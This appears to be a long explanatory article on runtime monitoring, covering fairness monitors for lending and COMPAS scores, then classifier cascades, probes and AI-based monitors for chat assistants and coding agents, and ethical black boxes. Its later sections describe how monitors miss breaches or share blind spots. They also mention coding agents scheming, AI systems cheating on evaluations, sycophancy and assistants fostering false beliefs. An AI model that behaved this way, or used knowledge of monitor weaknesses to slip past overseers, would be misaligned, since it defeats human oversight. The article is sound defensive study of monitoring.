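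The 95 per cent here applies to a single check of the data, but a monitor checks after every decision, and each check is another chance to be wrong. If 20 checks were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 64 per cent. Successive checks on a running total share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing. A range of this kind contains the true value with the stated probability at any moment chosen in advance. However, Henzinger and colleagues prove for a fair coin that, on an endless run, the range will exclude the true value at some point with probability 1.

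They therefore distinguish two guarantees. A *pointwise sound* monitor is right with probability at least 1 − δ at each moment. A *uniformly sound* monitor has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being right at all moments together, including every future one. In symbols, the difference is only where "for all t" stands:

- pointwise: for all t, P(the true value is in the range at time t) ≥ 1 − δ
- uniform: P(for all t, the true value is in the range at time t) ≥ 1 − δ

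The uniform guarantee requires wider ranges. Cano and colleagues give the margin for a constant rate as

margin = √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t).

For the bank's 2,000 decisions per group, this is 7.0 points instead of 3.3. The gap could then be anything from 6 points in favour of younger applicants to 22 points against them. If the observed rates stayed at 60 and 52 per cent, the two formulas would require roughly these numbers of applicants in each group:

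| What the bank wants to establish | Right at each moment | Right at all moments |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours older applicants | 1,400 | 6,300 |
| The lasting gap exceeds five points | 9,700 | 47,000 |

The right guarantee depends on how the monitor is used. A regulator who examines the figures once, on a date fixed beforehand, can use the narrower range. An operator who retrains the model at the first alert needs the wider one, because otherwise an alert will eventually come even if the model is fair. A bank that checks daily and publishes the first favourable result also needs the wider range, because repeated checks raise the chance that an unfair model will look fair on at least one day.

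### What the ranges assume

All these figures assume that the approval rate stays constant and that one decision does not affect the next. Neither assumption is safe for a bank in the middle of an advertising campaign. Cano and colleagues give the example of two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time, with one tossed for a long stretch before the other. Heads and tails balance in the long run, but a monitor designed for a single coin would report a bias with high confidence during the first stretch. A bank that processed its applications town by town could trigger the same error.

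Henzinger and colleagues allow for some dependence by modelling the system as a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The method works well if the monitor can observe every state. In simulations of lending and college admissions, the ranges centred on the true values, and each update took between 13 and 54 microseconds. The monitor stored at most a few dozen numbers.

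Monitoring is much harder when part of the system's state is hidden. In another simulated bank, the monitor saw each applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score. It needed an upper limit on the *mixing time*, roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the system, and the only available limit was very pessimistic. After about 700 million steps the estimate had nearly settled, but the range still covered every possible value. Henzinger and colleagues calculated that narrowing the margin on demographic parity to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations, which makes the guarantee useless to a bank even though it is mathematically correct.

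Some questions about a system have no answer unless we assume something about how it may change. A lender could treat two groups alike for ten years and then stop, and no record of those years would reveal the change in advance. Cano and colleagues prove the corresponding result for coins. If a coin's bias may change in any way at any time, no monitor can guarantee anything useful about the long-run share of heads.

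### Outcomes that come late or never

Demographic parity needs only the decisions, so a monitor can start checking it at once. Equalized odds also needs each person's actual outcome, which may not be known for years.

Baumeister and colleagues ran into this delay when they replayed the Broward County data on COMPAS screenings from 2013 and 2014 through their monitor as if the events were happening live. They set k to 100, the prior to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.1. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so nobody can call a high-risk label a false positive until two years have passed without a new offence. A new offence can come to light much sooner, but the program waits 730 days for every defendant before counting the case. If it counted reoffenders as soon as they appeared, the early figures would contain only those who reoffended quickly.

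Once the first two-year periods ended, the false positive rates for black and white defendants diverged quickly. The monitor established unfairness in less than a month, and the gap stayed well above the threshold afterwards. Baumeister and colleagues argue that two years without a verdict matter comparatively little for a tool that courts use for much longer. That is reasonable for later defendants, but the first verdict would have come in early 2015, after every screening in the data, so the monitor could not have spared any of those defendants an unfair score. The replay also tested the monitor on a disparity that was already public. It shows that the method can find a large disparity, but it is little evidence that the method can find subtler ones.

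From the first weeks, a monitor could have compared the shares of black and white defendants labelled high-risk. This would have given early warning of a gap, but a gap can come from bias in the tool, different rates of reoffending, or both.

A bank learns whether an approved applicant repays, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Cano and colleagues note that the classical machine-learning account of lending assumes the bank finds out in either case. Without that assumption, equal opportunity is very difficult to monitor. Suppose 900 younger applicants repaid their loans and the bank refused 800 others. If none of the 800 would have repaid, the bank approved every creditworthy young applicant. If all 800 would have repaid, it approved 53 per cent. The repayment records are the same in both cases. The bank could narrow this range by approving a small random sample of the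 people it would normally refuse, at the cost of some bad loans.

Predictions can also change the outcomes that people use to evaluate them. If a judge jails a defendant because of a high-risk score, the defendant loses most opportunities to reoffend, and the score may look like a false positive even if it was right. Reoffending data include only the offences that came to light, so if police watch one group more closely, its members will appear to reoffend more often.

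### Decisions that change the population

Even a system that treats each day's applicants fairly can widen the gap between groups over time. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) describe a bank that approves eligible people from two groups at equal rates. If one group starts with much lower credit scores, the bank may lend to more people in that group who then default. Each default lowers the borrower's score, and the group falls further behind. Voice assistants can produce a similar feedback loop. They work less well for people with non-native accents, some of whom stop using them, and the company then has even less speech from such people to train on.

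The 2023 monitor tracks the difference between the two groups' average credit scores. It can't simply average the scores of everybody who has applied, because earlier scores come from a population that has since changed. It gets around this by removing the known changes from each score, averaging the results, and adding the changes back:

estimate at time t = average of (score at time s − total change before s), for s from 1 to t, + total change before t.

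Suppose a group has 1,000 members, and each repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 1 while each default lowers it by 1. A single repayment raises the group's average by 0.001, so after 200 more repayments than defaults, the average has risen by 0.2. If the next applicant has a score of 6.2, the monitor subtracts 0.2 and uses the resulting 6.0, along with the earlier adjusted scores, to estimate the starting average. It then adds 0.2 back to estimate the current average. Like the other monitors, it outputs a range. Each update took about 3 microseconds.

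Henzinger and colleagues ran this monitor on simulated lending under two policies. One maximised the bank's reward, while the other also enforced equal opportunity in each round of decisions. In the long run, the gap in average credit scores was smaller under the policy without the fairness constraint, which matches the results of earlier simulations.

The simulation shows that a bank can pass a fairness check on each round of decisions and still make the groups more unequal. It does not show that banks should ignore fairness, because the simulated borrowers behaved according to assumptions in the program and the measure favours cautious lending. A refused applicant's score stays the same, so a bank that lent nothing to the disadvantaged group would never lower the group's average score, but it would also deny the group every chance to improve.

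The monitor makes few assumptions about how the bank decides or who repays, but its other assumptions would be hard for a real bank to meet. It requires the exact amount by which each repayment or default changes the average. The calculations treat repayment as immediate, although a borrower may take years to default. They also treat each applicant as a random draw from the whole group, although people who expect a refusal may not apply.

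### Similar people, different decisions

Group rates can be equal while individuals suffer arbitrary treatment. A bank that refused every tenth applicant for no reason would satisfy demographic parity. *Individual fairness* requires instead that similar people receive similar decisions. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, express this and related requirements as

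if d_X(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d_Z(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ.

Here x and x′ are the data about two people, and D(x) and D(x′) are the decisions about them. The distance d_X measures how different the people are, and d_Z how different the decisions are. The constants ε and δ set how close people and decisions, respectively, must be to count as similar, and δ no longer means an error probability. For a yes-or-no decision, two people within distance ε of each other must get the same answer.

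The tool Clemont compares each new decision with all earlier ones. If it finds a similar person who received a different decision, it raises an alert and lists every such case for a human reviewer to compare. A list of specific cases is more useful to a loan officer than a change in a percentage. It also involves no statistical estimate, so the reviewer only has to check whether the data are right and whether the people were alike in the ways that matter.

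Clemont needs more storage than a monitor for group rates, because it has to keep every past decision, including the personal data behind it, while a group-rate monitor can discard each case after updating a few counts. Clemont's search also takes longer as the history grows, although Gupta and colleagues made it fast enough for practical use. Each check took only a few milliseconds on three standard collections of data about people (1,000 German credit records, about 6,200 COMPAS records and about 48,800 US census records).

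In tests, the monitor found many conflicts in some models and none in others. It found conflicting decisions in 1.8 per cent of cases for one ordinary model trained on the COMPAS data and 55.4 per cent for another. Training methods designed to improve fairness generally lowered these rates, but some conflicts remained. Gupta and colleagues see this as a reason to monitor even models trained to be fair.

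Not every conflict is unjust. A bank that requires a credit score of at least 650 will approve an applicant with 650 and refuse one with 649. Any fixed cut-off separates some people who are nearly identical. A reviewer might reasonably accept that conflict but reject one in which the applicants differed notably only in age.

The definition of similarity determines which unfair decisions the monitor can find. If the definition counts postcode as a relevant difference, two applicants with the same income from different neighbourhoods are not similar, and the monitor will not compare them. If ethnicity and neighbourhood largely coincide, a bank could then refuse most applicants from one ethnic group without triggering an alert. The monitor would also miss an unfair standard that a bank applied to everybody, such as a rule refusing all applicants who had taken a career break to raise children.

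### Why fairness measures conflict

A system often cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once, so an operator who monitors them all must still choose which to require. Suppose a risk tool satisfies equalized odds exactly by giving a high-risk label, in each of two groups, to 70 per cent of those who will reoffend and 20 per cent of those who will not. The groups differ in their *base rate*, the share who reoffend.

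| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 350 | 140 |
| Others with a high-risk label | 100 | 160 |
| Share of the group with a high-risk label | 45% | 30% |
| Share of high-risk labels that prove right | 78% | 47% |

The tool fails demographic parity because 45 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other receive the label. Better engineering will not help. If b is the base rate, the share of a group with the label is

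false positive rate + b × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

If the two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates (b), the tool can label equal shares of both groups only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. It would then label reoffenders and everyone else at the same rate, which would make it useless. The conflict is milder when a requirement allows some tolerance. In this example, the gap in shares is half the gap in base rates, so a tolerance of 10 points would allow base rates to differ by up to 20 points.

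The bottom row shows another conflict. A high-risk label is right 78 per cent of the time in group 1 and 47 per cent in group 2, so a judge who gives the label the same weight for everybody will be too harsh on group 2. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a tool cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable labels across groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores in the same year.

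These are theorems, so a larger data set, or a better model that still made mistakes, would not remove the conflict. Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most in each case. A defendant who will not reoffend has most reason to care about false positive rates, because they measure the risk of being wrongly labelled dangerous. A judge who must act on the label needs it to mean the same for everybody. Somebody who believes the recorded base rates reflect past discrimination may give more weight to equal shares. Each position has a serious moral argument behind it, and nobody can settle which is right from the monitor's data.

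Group and individual fairness can also conflict when an operator tries to correct a disparity. Cano and colleagues describe enforcers that keep a running count and reverse some decisions to bring the overall rate within a target range by a set time, which an enforcer that checks a single application cannot do. They suggest separate acceptance thresholds for each group as a gentler method. The bank might approve younger applicants with a score of at least 630 and older ones with at least 650. Approval rates would move closer together, but a 29-year-old and a 31-year-old who both scored 640 would receive different answers. A monitor for individual fairness that ignored age would flag this difference in treatment.

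The bank's five-point limit already reflects one side of this dispute. It protects younger people's access to credit, and a gap above the limit would be a breach even if it arose entirely because fewer younger applicants could repay.

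## Judging the conduct of conversational systems and agents

The bank's monitor can compare approval rates because every loan decision is a yes or a no. Suppose the bank also runs a chat assistant that explains refusals, and requires it to give the real reason and mention the right to appeal. The assistant can phrase both honest and misleading explanations in thousands of ways, so the monitor has to interpret the text to check whether it complies, because counting outcomes won't show this.

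### From a transcript to a score

A monitor for a conversational system works from a transcript of the user's messages and the system's replies. Some systems are *agents*, which carry out a task in several steps, for example by searching files, running commands and sending emails. An agent's transcript also includes these actions and their results. The monitor turns the transcript into a score, such as a probability of a breach or a grade from "none" to "severe". The operator decides beforehand which scores block a reply, which only flag the conversation, and which send it to a human reviewer.

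The bank can produce the score with a *classifier*, a model that engineers train on labelled examples, here explanations that people have marked as honest or misleading. A classifier can be small and fast, but the bank may have to retrain it whenever the policy changes. Alternatively, the bank can give a general language model the transcript and a written policy, and ask it for a rating. The bank can then change the policy by editing a paragraph, but each check usually costs more and the result depends on the policy's wording.

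The wording of a monitor's instructions can change its results considerably. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used language models to identify values in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. When the instructions counted only values that users stated explicitly, the model found some in 45 per cent of conversations. When they also counted values that users strongly implied, the figure was 64 per cent. Both figures are valid, but an operator who switched from the first instructions to the second halfway through a year would see a rise that users had not caused.

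The monitor also needs enough context. "Yes, that's all you need to do" may be a correct answer to one applicant and a serious error to another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs for stopping Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The older design checked the user's input and Claude's output separately. The newer one checked the output together with the input. It refused about half as many queries in live traffic (0.038 per cent instead of 0.073) and was harder to defeat, but it needed 50 per cent more computing because it used a larger model to check the output.

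### A million interactions and 100 breaches

Most monitors of this kind look for rare events, which makes even an accurate detector produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system has a million interactions, of which 100 breach a requirement. A detector catches 95 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else:

- true alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

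Fewer than one in 100 of the detector's alerts is correct. Its error rates are respectable, but only one interaction in 10,000 involves a breach, so nearly all the alerts come from harmless interactions. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless interaction in 10,500.

Reviewing these 10,094 alerts at five minutes each takes 841 hours. If the million interactions are one day's traffic, the operator needs about 105 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they will spend nearly all of their time dismissing false alarms. A reviewer who has just dismissed 100 alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one too quickly. If the detector blocks replies without review, it wrongly refuses about 10,000 people a day.

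Could the operator do without a detector and review a random sample? The chance that a random 1 per cent of the traffic includes at least one of the 100 breaches is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

Reviewers would read 10,000 interactions, almost as many as the detector flagged, and find one breach on average instead of 95. They would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach.

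Random sampling is still worth some of the reviewers' time, because it doesn't depend on the detector. If the detector systematically misses some kind of breach, reading its alerts won't reveal the problem. A random sample also puts an upper bound on how common breaches are likely to be. If reviewers read 10,000 random interactions and find no breaches, the operator can be about 95 per cent confident that there are fewer than 300 per million. This bound is useful for frequent breaches but not for rare and serious ones. The sample has only a 5 per cent chance of including any of the five breaches that the detector missed.

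### Cheap filters and costly checks

Operators can reduce the number of false alerts with a *cascade*, in which a cheap first check screens everything and a more careful one examines only what the first check flagged. Suppose the second check confirms 90 per cent of the true alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones:

| | Breaches | Harmless interactions | Share of cases that are breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
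| All interactions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second check | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

Reviewers now have about 286 alerts to read, which takes three people a day instead of 105. But they also miss nine or ten more breaches, because a second check can only remove cases from the list.

The arithmetic assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI systems that test computer security, gives the general rule that, if the mistakes are independent, the two detection rates multiply, and so do the two false alarm rates. In its example, where one case in 20 is a real finding, a second check raises the share of correct alerts from 14 to 57 per cent. If the second check in the table misread half of the first check's false alerts in the same way, reviewers would face 5,000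 false alerts instead of 200.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a computer security system in which simple detectors and rules cut 422,509 log events a day to 85 alerts for a language model. The model kept 22 or 26 of these, depending on which model was used. Another 21 severe signals bypassed the model. Human analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which only two or three were false. The model calls cost between 7 and 76 cents a day. Log entries are more uniform than conversations, so a monitor for honesty or respect is unlikely to produce so few false alarms.

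Human reviewers can cost more than computing. According to *Escalate or Close* (2026), which concerns attacks on websites, screening ten million short requests a day with an inexpensive language model would cost about $93,000 a year, or roughly $0.000025 per request. If a human reviewer costs $30 an hour and takes five minutes per request, each review costs $2.50, about 98,000 times as much. Sending one request in 10,000 to a reviewer would then cost over $900,000 a year, about ten times as much as the screening. Conversations are longer than web requests, so both screening and human review would cost more.

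A cascade can miss many attacks if its first check is too crude. *Escalate or Close* also tested filters that needed even less computation than the language model and were placed in front of it, each passing on the 20 per cent of requests it ranked most suspicious. The language model alone caught 99 per cent of one kind of attack absent from the training data. With a filter based on short sequences of characters or words in front of it, the cascade caught 19 per cent. With a filter that used fixed rules instead of learning from examples of attacks, the cascade caught 97 per cent, though this filter also did badly on another kind of attack. An operator who knows only how the filter performs on familiar breaches may not notice such a loss.

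Some cascades escalate cases that score close to the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) examines one such cascade, in which a wider margin around the threshold takes more computation but misses fewer breaches. The margin's width hardly affected accuracy on most of the data sets. On one collection of toxic comments, however, the threshold was a score of 0.15, and a margin of 0.15 sent most cases to the computationally intensive last stage.

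### Anthropic's cascade in live use

Cunningham and colleagues report results on real traffic for a cascade of classifiers that guards against weapons-related requests. In their first version, a small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10 per cent to a larger one that needed three times as much compute per check. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per check, the small one uses 0.33 units on every exchange, and the larger one adds an average of 0.10. The small classifier therefore accounted for 77 per cent of the compute, so any large further saving had to come from the first stage.

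The team replaced the small classifier with a *linear probe*. As a language model writes, its layers compute lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Claude already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per *token* (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They smooth the probe's score over recent tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger further checks. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent.

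From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran this version on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a *shadow deployment*, in which a monitor normally scores real conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. Because the probe uses almost no computation, the average computation per exchange falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, which is consistent with the eightfold reduction the team reports.

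| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the final version of the system with the first generation. The added computation fell from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent, and refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. However, the older design refused only 0.073 per cent once the team had set its thresholds for this comparison. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, so the probe's main contribution was to reduce computation.

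The 0.05 per cent figure includes all refusals, justified or not. Anthropic presents it as the rate for harmless queries, which is a fair approximation if very few people ask for help with weapons. In that case, though, most refusals are mistakes. If 20 queries in a million were real attempts to get help with weapons and the system refused them all, the other 480 of its 500 refusals would go to people with harmless questions. That may be acceptable when the weapon could kill thousands, but it would be harder to justify for a rule about tone.

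*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Google researchers, describes a similar arrangement of a probe followed by a language model with written instructions. The probe's training data include "hard negatives", harmless conversations that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, because a probe trained only on obvious cases tends to flag too much.

### The values Claude expresses

Blocking help with weapons requires defining the breach in advance. Huang and colleagues instead examined which values Claude expressed in practice. They collected 700,000 conversations from 18 to 25 February 2025, about 91 per cent of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Factual requests, such as one for the capital of France, reveal little about values, so they first used a language model to select the 308,210 conversations (44 per cent) that called for subjective judgement.

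Huang and colleagues used Clio, a tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to influence the reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and summarised each value it found in one to four words. If a user complained that a job did not match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". To protect privacy, the model recorded users' values only if users had stated them.

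The result was a list of 3,307 values for Claude and 2,483 for users. The most common for Claude were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of the selected conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent). Others depended on the subject, with "healthy boundaries" appearing unusually often in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

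The model also rated how Claude responded to each user's values:

| Claude's response | Share of selected conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance, including refusals | 3.0% |
| No clear values to respond to | 35.7% |

Claude most often resisted strongly when users requested harmful, explicit or unethical content. When it supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values about 20 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this shows suitable responsiveness or *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree.

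The rarest labels on the list were the most useful for monitoring. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about 0.01 per cent of the selected conversations, or roughly 30 each. They pointed to possible cases of users getting round Claude's safeguards, which the team passed on to Anthropic's safety staff. A monitor with a fixed list of breaches could have missed these cases if nobody had thought to include them. However, to protect privacy, the method discards any label that occurs in only one or a few conversations, so the results could omit a single grave incident.

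Six reviewers checked the model's work on a sample of 80 conversations and found the labels for Claude's values acceptable in 98.8 per cent, those for users' values in 93.8 per cent and the response ratings in 90 per cent. These figures are probably generous, because the reviewers were meant to think of values themselves but then judged whether the model's list covered them. That test is easier to pass than a comparison with an independently written list. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how often two reviewers agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement came from the model's errors.

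Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one of Claude's values. When a user asks for a prayer, "religious devotion" shapes the text, but it is odd to call it Claude's value. The reviewers found that the model often recorded "strong support" when Claude had written persuasive text on request, so the 28.2 per cent figure is likely too high. Huang and colleagues add that Claude may tend to see helpfulness in another Claude's replies because its own training stressed helpfulness.

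Expressing a value often also doesn't amount to good conduct, because a reply can be thorough and professional but still wrong. The bank could learn from such a list that its assistant usually expresses "transparency", but it would still need to check separately whether the reasons given to applicants were true.

### Conversations that may weaken users' autonomy

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) brought one ethical concern closer to a requirement that a monitor could check. In *Who's in Charge?*, they call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. An assistant can contribute to this by confirming a delusion, telling someone that their partner is a bad person, or writing every message in a courtship.

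What a user really values is seldom clear from a transcript, so the team mainly measured the *potential* for these three kinds of harm. They wrote a scale for each, from "none" to "severe". On the scale for value judgements, helping users clarify their own values counts as "none". Regularly asking the assistant things like whether one is a good person counts as "moderate", and systematically relying on its moral judgement counts as "severe". Four more scales covered conditions that might increase the risk: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

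The team applied the scales to 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that appeared irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the remaining 110,233 (7.35 per cent).

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three harms at that level, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Users showed severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. A monitor with a limited budget could therefore find more cases by concentrating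 on personal subjects.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or made accusations because of them. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted on the assistant's guidance and showed signs of regret, such as saying that a message "wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the assistant.

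In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, while those with signs of regret were rated below it. An operator who used customer satisfaction to monitor ethical behaviour would therefore miss many of these cases and might even reward them. In the same data, the problem appears to have grown between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of users who leave ratings may also have changed.

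To test the grading behind these rates, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same grade as the person in 74 per cent of cases and was within one level in 96 per cent. This is decent agreement for a four-level scale, but the 96 per cent includes any cases where one rated the behaviour moderate and the other severe.

The low base rate creates a larger uncertainty. A rate of 0.076 per cent amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1 per cent of those that Opus graded. If Opus wrongly graded 1 per cent of the conversations it received as severe, false alarms alone could account for the whole figure. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule this out, because at that error rate a test on 50 ordinary conversations would show no false alarms about 60 per cent of the time. The test set also deliberately included many severe cases, which helps to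 measure missed cases but makes the test less informative about false alarms in normal traffic.

The scale for treating the assistant as an authority produced false alarms. Among 539 conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe, the second most common pattern was users ordering the assistant to act as their servant, which is the reverse of what the scale should detect. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the mistake and warn against reading their rates as precise. The conversation summaries are better evidence that the problem exists than the percentages are of how common it is.

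The first stage also lost some cases. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, Haiku removed about 12 per cent of those that the full grading rated moderate or severe on any scale. The loss was greater for mild cases. The team accepted this loss and so avoided running the expensive model on nearly 1.4 million conversations.

### Agents and the order of events

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable on their own. Reading a customer file is normal for a bank's agent, and so is sending an email, but emailing the file to a stranger is a breach. Whether a command is acceptable can also depend on the task. A monitor therefore has to read the instructions, actions and results together, which takes a lot of time or computation when transcripts are long.

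Timing also matters more for agents than for chatbots. A monitor can hold back a chatbot's reply until the check is done, but an agent may delete a file in the middle of a task. The rule-based enforcer for care robots responded in less than a tenth of a second, whereas a large language model reading a long transcript can take much longer. Checking each action before it happens prevents more harm than checking afterwards, but it is harder and slows the agent down. If the check comes afterwards, the operator may have to repair the damage.

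OpenAI uses one of its most capable models to monitor its internal coding agents, checking their work after it is done. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, the company reported on five months of use and tens of millions of *trajectories*, the records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers cases such as coherent scheming. The company said faster checks might eventually let it examine actions before agents carry them out.

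The alert rate of fewer than one in 10,000 trajectories is manageable for human reviewers, but it does not show how many breaches the monitor missed. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and conspicuous breaches are probably easier for the monitor to catch too.

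The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured misses more directly for a monitor that looks for cheating when AI systems take the institute's tests. It compared the monitor's results with examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It had also revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. A measured miss rate may also change over time. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for the institute in December that frontier models, the most capable ones, are becoming harder to monitor.

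### When the monitor has the same blind spots

One frontier AI agent is typically used to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If both come from the same company, they may have learned the same mistakes.

Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly tells applicants that they lose the right to appeal after 30 days, and a monitor based on the same model has the same error and passes the explanation. If 60 of 100 breaches come from this error and the monitor catches 95 per cent of the rest, it catches only 38 of the 100. A test on invented examples of rudeness and evasion would still show a detection rate of 95 per cent, because it would not cover this error.

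The screening test in the autonomy study has a version of this problem. The 12 per cent of cases that Haiku missed are cases that Opus recognised, so any kind of manipulation that neither model recognises is left out of the calculation. Comparison with human ratings could expose such a gap, but the ratings covered only 50 conversations, which the team chose partly using grades from an earlier version of the classifier.

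*Agentic Security* counts two prompts to the same model as one detector with a longer delay. It recommends that the second check use another provider's model, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake. Anthropic's cascade supports using a different kind of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. The probe gets its information from the model it monitors, but it uses activations while the classifier uses text, so monitors from the same company can still make different mistakes.

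A monitor closely related to the model it judges may also have advantages. Huang and colleagues suggest that Claude may be better than other models at recognising the principles behind Claude's replies. The strongest available model may also notice subtle breaches that an older or smaller one would miss. If an operator chooses a weaker monitor only because it is different, the monitor's extra mistakes could outweigh the benefit of making them independently of the model it judges. Using both kinds of monitor costs more, and sending transcripts to a second provider lets another company see users' conversations.

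The bank's most useful second check may be a simple program, rather than a language model, that compares the deadline in each explanation with the one in the bank's appeals policy. It would catch the 30-day error every time, but it would miss subtler ways of discouraging applicants from appealing. To find those, the bank could have people who know the policy read a small random sample of conversations, including ones that the monitor had passed. If the assistant gave the wrong deadline in 1 per cent of its explanations, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such error.

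## What an ethical black box records

The bank's reviewers can sample old conversations only if something has stored them. The ethical black box, the counterpart of an aircraft's flight recorder, does this. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka argued that investigators need its data to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without it. Winfield's blog post of the same name (2017) goes too far in calling proper investigation impossible without a recorder, since witnesses can often describe what a robot did. But they can't see what it sensed or why it chose one movement over another.

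Larger aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. Early recorders stored little more than navigation data, control surface positions and the pilots' control inputs, while modern ones store more than 1,000 quantities. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for similar recorders in social robots, which are designed to interact with people.

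### Three kinds of record

The draft stores everything as labelled text, in three kinds of record:

- One "meta data" record (MD) describes the robot. It names the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details.
- One "data data" record (DD) describes the store. It gives the number of operational records, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the position where the next one will go.
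- Many "robot data" records (RD) describe the robot's operation.

Each field starts with a four-character label. These fields come from the draft's examples for small wheeled robots:

| Field as stored | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ebbT 16:40:20:000` | The recorder's clock showed 16:40 and 20.000 seconds |
| `actV 001:-175.54` | Actuator 1, the left wheel, was at an angle of −175.54 |
| `irSe 006:0.23` | Infrared sensor 6 read 0.23 |
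| `decC 0020:obstacle detected` | The robot took decision 20, because it had detected an obstacle |
| `txtC Halt` | The user gave the command "Halt" |
| `camF 01:00307200:` | An image of 307,200 bytes from camera 1 follows |

According to the draft, decision 20 here means turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right. Each manufacturer or operator chooses its own codes, so the list of codes must be kept with the log for an investigator to interpret the number. The investigator can also check the reason against the infrared sensor readings from that moment. Six of the eight sensors read 0.05, while sensors 6 and 7 read 0.23 and 0.15, which fits an obstacle on one side.

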